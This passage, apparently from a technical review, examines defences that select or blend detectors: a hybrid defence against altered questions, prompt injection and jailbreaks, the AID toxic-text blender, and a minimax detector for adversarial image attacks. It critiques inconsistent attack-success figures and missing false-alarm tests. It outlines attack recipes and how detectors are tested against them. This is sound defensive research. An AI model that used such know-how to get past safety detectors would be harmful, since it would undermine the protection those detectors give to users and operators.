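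The results were very different on the altered questions. Hard selection answered 17% of the altered FEVER questions correctly, compared with 76% for the geometric expert and 24% for the model with no defence. On all four altered sets, the undefended model gave more correct answers than either selector. Abouzaid and colleagues report accuracy improvements of up to 64.92 points under attack. That figure is the difference between hard selection's 89.38% on the one-fifth of altered FEVER questions it answered and the undefended model's 24.46% on all of them. As a share of all the altered FEVER questions, hard selection's correct answers were about 8 points lower than the undefended model's.

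Whether this is a failure depends on what the defence is for. Refusing altered questions is right if they all come from attackers. But these alterations are meant to leave the question readable, and ordinary users also make typos and choose unusual synonyms. A system that refuses most questions with such changes would also turn away many of those users.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of how language models decline to answer, describes a measure called effective reliability, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. On the clean questions, hard selection scores 77, 59, 79 and 83 on FEVER, HotpotQA, CSQA and SIQA, against 44, 59, 69 and 74 for soft aggregation. On the altered questions, soft aggregation leads on FEVER, HotpotQA and CSQA, with 16, 12 and 12 against 15, 6 and 10, although hard selection has the lower attack success rate on those three sets. The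 geometric expert scores between 41 and 53 on the altered sets, well above both selectors. Refusals earn no credit under this measure, so it suits an operator who expects useful answers to altered questions. An operator who wants to block those questions would prefer hard selection on FEVER, HotpotQA and CSQA.

A fairer test would compare the systems when they refuse equally often. The geometric expert could be included if it withheld answers that fell below a confidence threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar design. They first trained models only to answer accurately, then used a separate confidence estimate to decide which answers to withhold. Across three models and three question sets, the average error rate was 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning, the method behind the hybrid's uncertainty expert, when both answered the same share of questions. A geometric expert with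 a threshold is therefore a serious and much simpler alternative to the selector.

### Attack success rates that don't fit their definition

If attack success means an incorrect prediction, the accuracy and attack success rate of a model that never refuses should sum to 100%. They do in Abouzaid and colleagues' breakdown of the undefended model's FEVER results by attack recipe. The model's accuracy was 11.72% after typos, 35.04% after TextFooler, 2.36% after TextBugger and 20.37% after PWWS, and the attack success rate was the remainder in each case.

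Elsewhere, accuracy and attack success rate sum to more than 100%. The undefended model's total is 110.70% on altered AERO questions (45.00% accuracy and 65.70% attack success), and the geometric expert's is 109.45% on altered FEVER. If the expert's accuracy of 76.25% is right, its attack success rate should be 23.75% rather than the published 33.20%, and hard selection's lead over the expert would shrink from 20 points to about 10.

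For the selectors, the published attack success rate is often close to the share of questions the system answered. Soft aggregation refused 70.09% of the altered FEVER questions and answered the other 29.91%, which is exactly its published rate. On HotpotQA it answered 23.58%, and the published rate is 23.48%. This would happen if every answered question counted as a successful attack, even when the answer was correct. But soft aggregation was correct on 77% of the altered FEVER questions it answered, so by the stated definition only about 6.8% of the attacks succeeded.

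In six of the twelve results for the selectors on altered questions, the published attack success rate is higher than the share of questions answered. For example, hard selection answered 20.89% of the altered CPIQA questions, but its attack success rate is 25.89%. A system can't give wrong answers to more questions than it answers, so either the two figures cover different questions or one of them is wrong.

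Changing the denominator to count only questions the model got right before the attack would give the hybrid's geometric expert an attack success rate of about 7% on FEVER, even further from the published 33.20%. The rates in Wang and colleagues' earlier paper on the geometric method match a calculation with that denominator.

Applying the stated definition to the accuracy and refusal figures gives much lower attack success rates:

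| Altered questions | Hard selection | Soft aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| HotpotQA | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| CSQA | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| SIQA | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| AERO | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| CPIQA | 3.3% | 8.1% |

The two selectors rank in the same order on every set. If the accuracy and refusal figures are correct, the comparison between the selectors is therefore less sensitive to the problem than the size of the defence's overall benefit is.

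The attacks may also have been fairly weak. Wang and colleagues tested the same geometric method on a BERT model with SIQA and CSQA questions, and TextFooler still succeeded in 80.50% and 86.40% of its attacks. The defended BERT answered only 11.62% and 7.61% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 75.51% and 70.54% for the hybrid's geometric expert. The hybrid's LLaMA-3 8B is much larger than BERT, which probably explains some of the difference. But TextFooler normally keeps querying its target until it finds a change that works, and it made about 52 queries per question against the defended BERT on SIQA. Abouzaid and colleagues call their versions of the word-level recipes "simple", which may mean that those versions searched less thoroughly.

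### More refusals than the experts make

The refusal figures also leave it unclear how the hybrid works, because hard selection refused more altered questions than its two experts could have refused between them when tested alone. On altered HotpotQA questions, the entropy expert refused 47.38% and the uncertainty expert refused 22.48%. Even if they never refused the same question, together they would have refused only 69.86% of the set, but hard selection refused 89.96%. On altered CSQA, the two experts' refusals sum to 71.21%, but hard selection refused 86.47%.

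A selector that only passes on the chosen expert's response could not refuse more often than its two experts combined. The hybrid may have an additional rule, such as refusing when the selector's confidence is low, or its experts may use different thresholds from those tested alone. Soft aggregation also refused more than the two experts' combined total on both sets, so the cause probably affects both selectors. Part of the hybrid's advantage over the single experts may therefore come from these extra refusals rather than from choosing or blending well.

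In some sets, the extra refusals also fall almost entirely on altered questions. Hard selection refused 0.08% of clean CSQA questions and 86.47% of altered ones, while neither single expert refused more than 37% of the altered ones. The semantic-shift feature could produce this separation if it leaked which questions had been altered, but the results do not prove that it did.

### Unfamiliar subjects

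The tests on AERO and CPIQA come closest to showing what happens when inputs differ from the training data. Both selectors were far more accurate than the undefended model on the clean questions. On CPIQA, hard selection was 91.37% accurate and soft aggregation 82.11%, compared with 45.00% for the undefended model. On AERO, both selectors were 92.50% accurate, compared with 49.00% for the undefended model.

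Abouzaid and colleagues list the refusal rates for these clean questions only as "TBC", so it is unclear how many questions the selectors answered. On CPIQA, hard selection would give fewer correct answers than the undefended model if it refused more than about half of the questions. A better guess is possible for AERO because it has only 80 questions. An accuracy of exactly 92.50% is possible only if a system answered all 80 or exactly 40. Both selectors are unlikely to have answered exactly half, so they probably answered every question, unless the accuracy covers all 80 questions regardless of refusals.

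Under attack, the undefended model's accuracy fell only from 49% to 45% on the aerospace questions (AERO), but from 45% to 27% on the climate questions (CPIQA). Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that the climate questions use more flexible language, which makes synonym attacks easier, while technical terms in aerospace are harder to replace. The origin of the questions may matter too. The dataset paper, *CPIQA*, describes 54,612 question-answer pairs that GPT-4o generated from 4,551 climate papers, and good results on one model's phrasing may not carry over to questions that people write.

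The most important omission is that neither subject has results for the entropy, uncertainty or geometric expert alone. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the selector still chose well or whether one expert would have done just as well. If all the experts were better than the undefended model, a selector that no longer made useful choices could still beat that model by a wide margin. The comparison between hard and soft selection on CPIQA is informative because the set is large and the gap is 16 points, but it shows only that one selector outperformed the other on new material, not that either was better than always using the same expert.

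### Attacks without harmless prompts

On the injection and jailbreak sets, the attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate. This is a reasonable measure for a detector, although it differs from the definition used for the question sets. However, a system could score a perfect 0% by refusing everything, so the results need a matching measure of false alarms.

Every prompt in the AdvBench and DAN tests is an attack, although harmless prompts were available for at least one of them. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the source of the DAN set, collected 15,140 prompts, of which only 1,405 were jailbreaks. *MoJE* (2024), a study of small jailbreak classifiers, combined jailbreaks from related collections with ordinary instructions and harmless role-play prompts to keep its detectors from becoming biased towards raising alarms.

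A detector can do well on standard tests and still have this bias. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested injection detectors on harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble instructions. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public sources. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A test made up only of jailbreaks would not reveal these false alarms.

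Shire and Kim also fixed every detector's threshold before testing and used it for all their test sets. Abouzaid and colleagues call their injection and jailbreak tests "zero-shot", meaning the system had no training on these attacks, but they used a different entropy threshold for each dataset. If they chose those thresholds using the test prompts, the results would be better than an operator could expect against an unknown attack.

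SafeGuard is more informative because it contains both harmless and malicious prompts, and *InjecGuard* (2024) drew on it for both kinds. Soft aggregation caught slightly more of the attacks than hard selection (91.79% against 90.38%), but its accuracy was much lower (58.16% against 82.65%). If accuracy covers all the prompts, most of that gap must come from harmless prompts that soft aggregation refused.

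The published figures allow a rough estimate of the false alarms. ProtectAI v1's accuracy, F1 and detection rate are consistent with each other if about 30% of the SafeGuard prompts are attacks. If so, hard selection would have refused about 21% of the harmless prompts and soft aggregation about 56%. These estimates are uncertain, partly because NeMoGuard's F1 is too high for its detection rate under the same definition, which suggests that Abouzaid and colleagues did not calculate F1 in the same way for every system. But the estimated difference is large and in favour of hard selection, even though soft aggregation had a slightly lower attack success rate on the same set.

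### Which selector separates attacks better

Comparing refusals of clean and attacked inputs gives the clearest case for hard selection. A good detector should refuse few clean inputs and many attacked ones.

| Dataset | Hard selection: clean / attacked refused | Soft aggregation: clean / attacked refused |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 14.11% / 81.11% | 28.72% / 70.09% |
| HotpotQA | 22.15% / 89.96% | 11.78% / 76.42% |
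| CSQA | 0.08% / 86.47% | 11.22% / 83.61% |
| SIQA | 0.31% / 96.81% | 9.37% / 97.92% |
| SafeGuard (clean rates estimated) | 21% / 90.38% | 56% / 91.79% |

On FEVER and CSQA, hard selection caught more attacks than blending and refused fewer clean inputs. On SIQA and SafeGuard, it caught slightly fewer attacks but refused far fewer clean inputs. The HotpotQA result is harder to judge because hard selection refused more attacks but also more clean inputs, and a different threshold might have removed the difference between the two selectors.

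This is a fairly consistent advantage for committing to one expert, and it does not depend on the faulty attack success rates. However, the comparison is between two trained selectors, and differences in how they were trained may explain part of the advantage. A leak through the semantic-shift feature could also have helped hard selection more than soft aggregation on the question sets. This could not have happened on SafeGuard, so the result there is more valuable, even though the false-alarm rates are only estimates.

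All the results come from LLaMA-3 8B. Abouzaid and colleagues leave other base models and attacks on the selector itself to future work. They report one figure for each result, with no range over repeated training runs. Such ranges can be wide for detectors of this kind. When Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times and chose its threshold on validation data each time, the threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.904.

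## Weighting safety detectors by where an input seems to come from

Hard selection did better than blending in the hybrid defence, but blending did better in a selector for content moderation. *AID* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) blended eight detectors of toxic and hateful text. The system did about as well with two detectors per text as with all eight, and did worse only when limited to one. Unlike the hybrid defence, *AID* also gives a mathematical argument for what the weights should be.

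### Eight detectors and a sentence embedding

The experts in AID (Adaptive Integration of Detectors) detect abusive language rather than jailbreaks or prompt injections. Six were trained on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group. The other two were trained on tweets labelled as hateful or offensive. An operator picks the labels that matter, and AID should flag any text that fits at least one of them.

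Each detector is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild one kind of data and can estimate how typical a new example is of that kind. Each trains only on unsafe text with its own label, so the threat detector measures how much a comment resembles threats without having learned what harmless comments look like. This is useful when nobody has collected harmless examples, but an ordinary comment may resemble a threat simply because both are short, informal English.

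The selector takes a sentence embedding h, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text x. It scores detector k as −θₖ · h, where θₖ is a learned list of the same length. A softmax turns these scores into weights wₖ(x), and the final score s(x) is the weighted sum of the detectors' own scores sₖ(x). The selector has no hidden layer. The public embedding model that Wang, Diao and colleagues cite produces 384 numbers per text, so a selector over eight detectors would have 8 × 384 = 3,072 parameters. All the parameters start at zero, so AID begins as a plain average of the detectors' scores, and training then adjusts the weights.

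The training should raise AUROC, but AUROC counts correctly ordered pairs of texts, and a count has no useful gradient. A smooth substitute that compares every unsafe text with every safe one becomes expensive for large batches. AID instead minimises

loss = (mean safe score + standard deviation of safe scores) − (mean unsafe score − standard deviation of unsafe scores)

If safe texts average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and unsafe texts average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the loss is (0.5 + 1) − (3 − 1) = −0.5. Moving the means further apart or reducing the spread of either group lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the blended score, so weights that make the detectors work well together lower it, even if each detector is poor by itself.

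### Posterior probabilities as weights

Theorem 1 in the paper describes an ideal case in which the unsafe text comes from K kinds, in known proportions π₁ to π_K. The density pₖ(x) is, roughly, how common texts like x are among unsafe texts of kind k, and p₀(x) is the same for safe text. If someone revealed that an unsafe text would be of kind k, the best score for detecting it would be log pₖ(x) − log p₀(x). In practice the kind is hidden. The theorem finds the estimate of that score with the smallest average squared error:

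s(x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) log pₖ(x) − log p₀(x), where wₖ(x) = πₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x)

Each weight wₖ(x) is the *posterior probability* that the text came from kind k, given the text and assuming that it is unsafe. This is because the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the unknown quantity over whatever remains uncertain, and here only the kind remains uncertain. If half of all unsafe texts are threats and half are insults, and a text is four times as common among threats as among insults, the weights are 0.8 for threats and 0.2 for insults.

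The weights assume that the text is unsafe, so they can't show whether it is. Even a polite comment receives weights that sum to one. Evidence of harm has to come from comparing pₖ with p₀, but AID has no detector that estimates p₀. Its autoencoders supply only something like log pₖ(x). The missing p₀ term is the same for every detector, so leaving it out doesn't change the ideal weights, but it does change how texts rank against each other. The trained selector has to make up for this somehow.

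### Why equal weights can do no better than chance

Theorem 2 uses an example with a single number x in place of a text. Safe inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0. The two unsafe kinds follow bell curves of the same width, one centred at μ₁ below zero and the other at μ₂ above zero and further away. With equal weights, the blended score is

(μ₁ + μ₂) x / 2 + constant

Since μ₁ + μ₂ is positive, this score rises with x. Unsafe inputs of the first kind lie to the left of the safe ones, so they tend to score lower.

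The table uses μ₁ = −3 and μ₂ = 4. The second and third columns give the best score if the kind were known. The posterior weights assume both kinds are equally common.

| Input | Score for kind 1 | Score for kind 2 | Equal weights | Posterior weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3, typical of kind 1 | 4.50 | −20.00 | −7.75 | 4.50 |
| x = 0, typical of safe inputs | −4.50 | −8.00 | −6.25 | −4.60 |
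| x = 4, typical of kind 2 | −16.50 | 8.00 | −4.25 | 8.00 |

With equal weights, the input at −3 scores below the safe input because the second detector assigns it an extremely low likelihood, which outweighs the first detector's score. With posterior weights, the second detector has almost no influence at −3, and both unsafe inputs score well above the safe one.

Wang, Diao and colleagues prove that equal weights give an AUROC of at most 0.5 in this setting, while the AUROC of posterior weights approaches 1 as the curves move apart. Their theorem covers only the first kind of unsafe input, although the task is to detect both. In the example, equal weights have an AUROC of about 0.02 on the first kind and 0.998 on the second, which averages to 0.51 over an even mixture. This average tends to 0.5 as the curves move apart, so the conclusion still holds for the full task, but with 0.5 as a limit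 rather than an upper bound.

The example rules out fixed equal weights when the kinds lie on opposite sides of safe inputs. It does not show that blending detectors is better than committing to one, because a hard selector that always took the larger of the two scores would give 4.5, −4.5 and 8, almost the same results as the posterior weights give.

### Is this the most powerful test?

The paper's abstract describes AID's structure as optimal in a Neyman-Pearson setting. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from 1933, applies to choosing between two fully known distributions, such as safe and unsafe text. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most unsafe text flags the inputs with the highest ratio of unsafe to safe density. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* shows that, as a result, no other score catches more unsafe text than this ratio at any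 false-alarm rate, so none has a higher AUROC.

Several kinds of unsafe text in fixed proportions still make up one distribution, with density

p_mix(x) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(x)

The most powerful score is therefore log p_mix(x) − log p₀(x). *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) states that, in this case, a test based on the mixture density has the highest average detection rate when each kind is weighted by its share. This score takes the logarithm of the average density, whereas AID's score averages the logarithms of the densities.

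The difference between them follows from the definition of the posterior weights:

wₖ = πₖ pₖ / p_mix

log pₖ = log p_mix + log(wₖ / πₖ)

Multiplying the second line by wₖ and adding up over the kinds gives

Σₖ wₖ log pₖ = log p_mix + Σₖ wₖ log(wₖ / πₖ)

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior weights to the prior proportions, written KL(w‖π). It measures how much the text has revealed about its kind, and it is zero when the text gives no clue. So

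log p_mix = Σₖ wₖ log pₖ − KL(w‖π)

Statisticians use the same identity to approximate complicated distributions, as *Variational Inference* (2016) describes. For AID, it means the score from Theorem 1 is the most powerful score plus a bonus for texts whose kind is obvious. When the K kinds are equally common, the bonus equals log K minus the entropy of the weights, so it lies between 0 and log K, which is 2.08 for eight kinds.

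Adding the same bonus to every text would not change the ranking. *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking* (2021) notes that any increasing transformation of the density ratio is equally good. A bonus that varies between texts can put them in the wrong order. Suppose text A fits only one of eight kinds, with a log ratio of 2.0 to the safe density, and text B fits all eight equally, with a log ratio of 1.5 for each. AID scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.5. The most powerful score is 2.0 − 2.08 = −0.08 for A and 1.5 for B, which reverses the order. Such overlap is realistic because one Wikipedia comment can be toxic, obscene and insulting at once.

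An example from statistics shows that the loss can make a test worse than chance. Lehmann (2006), in *On likelihood ratio tests*, considered harmless inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two unsafe kinds that mirror each other, with densities f(x) and f(1 − x). Among tests that treat the two kinds alike, the most powerful one uses the average density. If f rises with x, but more and more slowly, a test based on the larger of the two densities is the worst possible, and flags a smaller share of unsafe inputs than of harmless ones.

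For example, f(x) = 1.5√x has this shape. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the average density catches 10.6% of unsafe inputs and the larger density catches 8.5%. AID's formula, with exact posterior weights, ranks the inputs in the same order as the larger density, so it also catches 8.5%. Its AUROC is 0.483, against 0.517 for the most powerful score. The practical difference is small because the unsafe inputs in this example are barely distinguishable from harmless ones, but the example proves that the weights in Theorem 1, which are optimal for squared error, are not always optimal for detection.

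The limit of log K is therefore reassuring only when the scores vary by much more than that. The autoencoders score embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, where log densities often differ by tens of points or more, so the bonus probably has little effect on AID's results. In any case, an operator who knew the densities could compute log p_mix directly with no extra work.

The limit is no reason to prefer blending either, because a selector that commits to the kind with the highest density has the same guarantee as AID. When the kinds are equally common, the largest log density is also within log K of log p_mix. This follows from a standard inequality for the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, given in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024).

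Fixed weights have no such guarantee. Averaging the log densities with the prior proportions gives log p_mix − KL(π‖w), where the divergence takes the two sets of weights in the opposite order and has no upper limit. It is about 11.6 at x = −3 in the Gaussian example. This average is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean, which *Softplus Regressions and Convex Polytopes* (2016) calls a logarithmic opinion pool, and one density near zero can pull the whole mean towards zero. Posterior weights prevent this because they give almost no weight to a kind that is very unlikely to have produced the text.

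### Large gains with weak detectors

Wang, Diao and colleagues split each dataset into three equal parts, one for training the detectors, one for training the selector and one for testing. The selector normally trained on 2,000 sentences, and each test used 10,000. The table gives AUROCs for AID and three simpler choices: the average of the detectors' scores, the largest score and the single detector that did best on that test.

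| Detectors | Text to flag | AID | Average | Maximum | Best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight autoencoders | toxic or offensive | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Eight autoencoders | toxic or hateful | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Eight autoencoders | obscene or threatening | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Three public detectors | hateful | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Three public detectors | offensive | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
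| Eight classifiers | toxic or offensive | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Eight classifiers | offensive | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

With the autoencoders, AID performs far better than every alternative, and it needs few labelled examples. A selector trained on 200 sentences reached 0.89 on "toxic or offensive", and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 6,000 sentences did not improve the score.

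AID's advantage nearly disappears when the detectors are good. Two of the three public detectors, both from the company Unitary, look for toxic and sexually explicit comments, and the third is a hate-speech classifier trained on tweets. AID beat their plain average by 0.01 on both tests. The last two rows use classifiers that Wang, Diao and colleagues trained on both safe and unsafe text. On "toxic or offensive", AID was slightly worse than the average. On offensive tweets alone, AID scored 0.91 and the classifier for offensive language scored 0.95, so an operator would have done better to use that classifier alone.

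Combining two good classifiers with different specialities had a clearer benefit. On "toxic or offensive", the toxicity classifier scored 0.89 and the offensive-language classifier scored 0.91. Averaging the two classifiers' outputs scored 0.92, and AID with just these two scored 0.94.

AID also works when detectors' scores have different scales. When Wang, Diao and colleagues paired the toxicity classifier with the autoencoder for offensive language, averaging their scores gave 0.62, the same as the autoencoder alone, probably because the autoencoder's wider range of scores dominated the average. AID scored 0.90, about as well as the classifier alone. Putting the scores on a common scale before averaging might have achieved much of this improvement without a learned selector.

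The results for the maximum are harder to interpret. Wang, Diao and colleagues describe the autoencoders' scores as higher for safer text, but their formula for the maximum treats higher scores as more dangerous. If they did not reverse the sign first, the maximum picked the detector for which the text was least familiar, which would be a poor form of hard selection.

### The weights may be doing the detecting

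The autoencoders do not specialise as the theory assumes. The one trained on severely toxic comments was the best or joint best of the eight on every label, including hateful and offensive tweets. The one trained on offensive tweets was the worst of the eight at finding them, with an AUROC of 0.61. Sending each text to the autoencoder trained on its own kind would therefore have been a bad strategy.

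Weights computed directly from the theorem did not work either. Wang, Diao and colleagues estimated the posterior probabilities by fitting a bell curve to the embeddings of each kind of unsafe text, without using labels for the task. On "toxic or offensive", the result was 0.64, below the plain average. They attribute this to poor probability estimates, which is plausible, but accurate estimates would not have made these detectors specialists.

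So how did AID reach 0.92? With two detectors, the blended score can be written as

s(x) = s₂(x) + w₁(x) · (s₁(x) − s₂(x))

Suppose detector 1 scores every text about 10 points higher than detector 2, whether or not the text is safe. The blended score is then about s₂(x) + 10 w₁(x). With two detectors, w₁(x) has the form of a logistic regression, a standard classifier, applied to the sentence embedding. Training can raise w₁ for texts that look unsafe and lower it for texts that look safe. AID would then detect unsafe text through its weights, even if neither detector could distinguish it from safe text.

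An experiment that added the detectors one at a time fits this explanation. On "toxic or offensive", the autoencoder for offensive language scored 0.62 alone. Adding the one for hateful language, which scored 0.66 alone, raised AID to 0.88, while the average of the two scored only 0.64. Starting with the toxicity autoencoder (0.70) and adding the one for severe toxicity (0.77) gave 0.90. A single detector always has a weight of 1, so the selector can use the embedding only once there are two detectors, and most of the improvement comes when the second is added. The improvement could also come from two weak detectors being strong on different texts, so the experiment does not settle the matter.

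The explanation would also account for the small gains with good detectors. The autoencoders trained on no safe text, whereas the selector trained on labelled examples of both safe and unsafe text. The classifiers had already learned to tell the two apart, so the selector had little to add.

A simple test would be to replace the eight detectors' scores with eight constants and train the selector as before. If AID still scored about 0.9, the detectors would be contributing very little. Another useful comparison would be a logistic regression trained on the same embeddings and 2,000 labels. The paper includes neither, so its results show that AID improves on weak detectors, but not that the improvement comes from choosing well among them.

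### Dropping detectors until one is left

AID's selector needs only the text, unlike the hybrid defence's, so it can decide which detectors to run before running any of them. Wang, Diao and colleagues used this in a sparse version of AID, which keeps the L largest weights for each text, sets the others to zero and rescales the kept weights to sum to one. They varied L from eight to one and averaged the AUROC over the eight single-label tasks.

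Removing detectors did not reduce performance until only one was left. Computing the weights took about a third as long as running one detector, so using two detectors instead of eight cuts the total computation for the weights and detectors by about 72%, not counting the sentence embedding. If the detectors run in parallel, the waiting time hardly changes.

This is evidence against relying on a single detector in this setting, and also against the idea that a blend needs many detectors. But the sparse version, as described, removes weights for each text from a selector that was trained to blend. A selector trained to pick one detector might have lost less performance.

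Hard selection also has a problem here because detectors can score on different scales. AUROC compares scores across texts. When each text goes to a single detector, AUROC compares the threat detector's score for one text with the insult detector's score for another. If one detector's scores are usually higher, the ranking partly reflects which detector the selector chose. Blending two or more detectors lets the selector adjust the score smoothly.

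If the weights themselves act as a classifier, the drop at L = 1 might come from losing most of that classifier rather than from losing the second detector's output. With two detectors left, their relative weight can still vary continuously and carry information from the embedding into the score. With one left, its weight is always 1, so the embedding can affect the score only through the choice of detector. Repeating the experiment with detectors on a common scale, and with a selector trained for each value of L, would help to separate these explanations.

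### One distribution for training and testing

In every task, the selector was trained and tested on text from the same distribution. If the unsafe training sentences were half toxic comments and half offensive tweets, the unsafe test sentences had the same split. The experiments therefore measure how well AID learns a known mixture of unsafe text. They do not test it on categories missing from training or on a mixture with different proportions.

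The theory suggests that a change in proportions would often be harmless. If toxic comments became nine times as common as offensive tweets, the ideal odds between the two weights would also rise ninefold. This would make little difference for a text that clearly belongs to one kind, because its weights are already close to 0 and 1, but it would matter more for ambiguous texts.

A new kind of unsafe text is a greater risk, because the softmax always splits all the weight among the existing detectors, even when none of them suits the text. If the weights act as a classifier, they would also depend on how closely the new text resembles the unsafe examples in the selector's training data. AID has no mechanism for updating its weights after training.

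Wang, Diao and colleagues list this among the system's limitations, along with the lack of tests against deliberate attacks. They leave open whether an attacker could manipulate the weights through a compromised detector or a trigger phrase planted in the text, and whether adaptive weighting would reduce or increase the damage.

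## Blending detectors for the worst case without training data

AID learned its posterior weights from labelled sentences, but a defender who gets detectors from other companies may have no examples to learn from. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) derives weights for a defender who has several finished detectors but no data for training or testing them. It assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the model under attack but not of the detectors, and can use several kinds of attack at once.

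The method computes new weights for each input from the detectors' outputs alone. It has no trained selector that could overfit to one set of attacks, but it also cannot learn which detectors are usually right.

### One miss counts as a failure

In the experiments, attacks make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The test comes from *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping team. They used different attacks to make several altered versions of each image and discarded those that did not fool the classifier. A detector succeeded on an image only if it caught every remaining version. By this standard, a detector that caught each of 13 attacks 95% of the time, with independent errors, would succeed on only 51% of images.

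Researchers had usually tested detectors on one kind of attack at a time, which can hide large weaknesses. Many attacks alter an image to maximise some objective, and the choice of objective affects where the altered image ends up. Maximising cross-entropy, a common choice, pushes the image well into the wrong class, while maximising Gini impurity pushes it towards the boundary between classes, where the classifier is undecided.

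Two of the detectors in the 2022 tests had opposite weaknesses. Feature squeezing simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, its average AUROC was 0.93 against one group of cross-entropy attacks but 0.74 against the matching Gini attacks. LID, which uses the geometry of the classifier's internal representations, scored 0.70 and 0.89 respectively. A good combination could exploit this difference. When a single miss counted as a failure, the five detectors in the study had average AUROCs on CIFAR-10 from 0.53 to 0.72. The highest was for NSS, which checks for disturbances in the statistical regularities of natural images.

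### From the worst case to a blend

Let pₖ be detector k's probability that the input is an attack, and let q be the combined score. If detector k's probability is right, the expected log loss of q is

−pₖ ln q − (1 − pₖ) ln(1 − q)

The defender doesn't know which detector to believe, so Granese and colleagues start by looking for the q that minimises the largest of these losses. They describe this minimax problem as computationally intractable, but with only two possible verdicts it has a simple solution. If some detectors' outputs are above 0.5 and others are below, the best q is 0.5. If all the outputs are on the same side, the best q is the output closest to 0.5. A defence that output 0.5 whenever its detectors disagreed would be of little use, which is a stronger reason to change the problem than computing time.

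Their replacement splits the loss into two parts. One is the entropy of detector k's own output, which no choice of q can reduce. The other is the KL divergence between the detector's output and q:

D(pₖ‖q) = pₖ ln(pₖ / q) + (1 − pₖ) ln((1 − pₖ) / (1 − q))

This is the *regret*, the extra loss from using q instead of trusting detector k, if detector k is right. The largest total loss can't exceed the largest entropy plus the largest regret. Since q affects only the regret, the method uses the q that minimises the largest regret.

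The new problem is a game between the defender, who picks q, and an opponent, who picks which detector will be right. The opponent can pick at random, with weights wₖ, and tries to maximise the average regret. The average regret is linear in the weights and convex in q, so von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem allows the min and the max to be swapped. The outcome is therefore the same if the opponent has to reveal the weights before the defender picks q.

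The defender's best reply to known weights follows from an identity:

Σₖ wₖ D(pₖ‖q) = I(w) + D(Σₖ wₖ pₖ ‖ q)

The last term is zero when q equals the blend Σₖ wₖ pₖ and positive otherwise, so the defender should blend the detectors with the opponent's weights. This leaves I(w), the *mutual information* between detector and verdict. Suppose someone picks a detector at random using the weights, then draws a verdict of "attack" or "harmless" using that detector's probability. The mutual information is how much one learns from the verdict, on average, about which detector produced it. It is zero if all the detectors agree and grows as they diverge. The opponent picks the weights that maximise it, and the defender blends the detectors with those weights.

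This derivation uses neither the true labels of inputs nor the detectors' track records. "Optimal" in the paper's title means that the score stays as close as possible, in the worst case, to whichever detector is right, not that the blend catches the most attacks at a given false-alarm rate.

### Only the least and most alarmed detectors count

For a fixed q, the regret is a convex function of pₖ, so the largest regret always belongs to the detector with the lowest or the highest output. All the detectors in between get zero weight. With a for the lowest output and b for the highest, the best q makes their two regrets equal, which gives

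logit(q) = (h(a) − h(b)) / (b − a)

Here logit(q) is ln(q / (1 − q)), and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice, in nats.

Suppose three detectors give 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90. The entropies at the extremes are h(0.02) = 0.098 and h(0.90) = 0.325, so

logit(q) = (0.098 − 0.325) / 0.88 = −0.258

and q is 0.436. The weights are 0.527, 0 and 0.473, and 0.527 × 0.02 + 0.473 × 0.90 does equal 0.436. The table compares this score with two simpler rules.

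| Rule | Score | Regret if 0.02 is right | Regret if 0.10 is right | Regret if 0.90 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax blend | 0.436 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 2.16 | 1.76 | 0 |

The minimax blend has the smallest worst-case regret, but the average has lower regret if either of the two quiet detectors is right.

Granese and colleagues find the weights with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a 1972 method for calculating how much information a communication channel can carry. The algorithm starts with equal weights, and each step multiplies detector k's weight by exp(D(pₖ‖q)), where q is the current blend, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Detectors that disagree most with the blend therefore gain weight. In the example, the first step changes the weights from one third each to 0.306, 0.257 and 0.437, and the blend rises from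 0.34 to 0.425. Further steps shrink the second weight towards zero.

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm takes 5 seconds per attack. An earlier version of the work, *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023), used a general-purpose optimiser that took 95 seconds. With two verdicts, the formula above gives the same answer without iteration.

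### One confident false alarm

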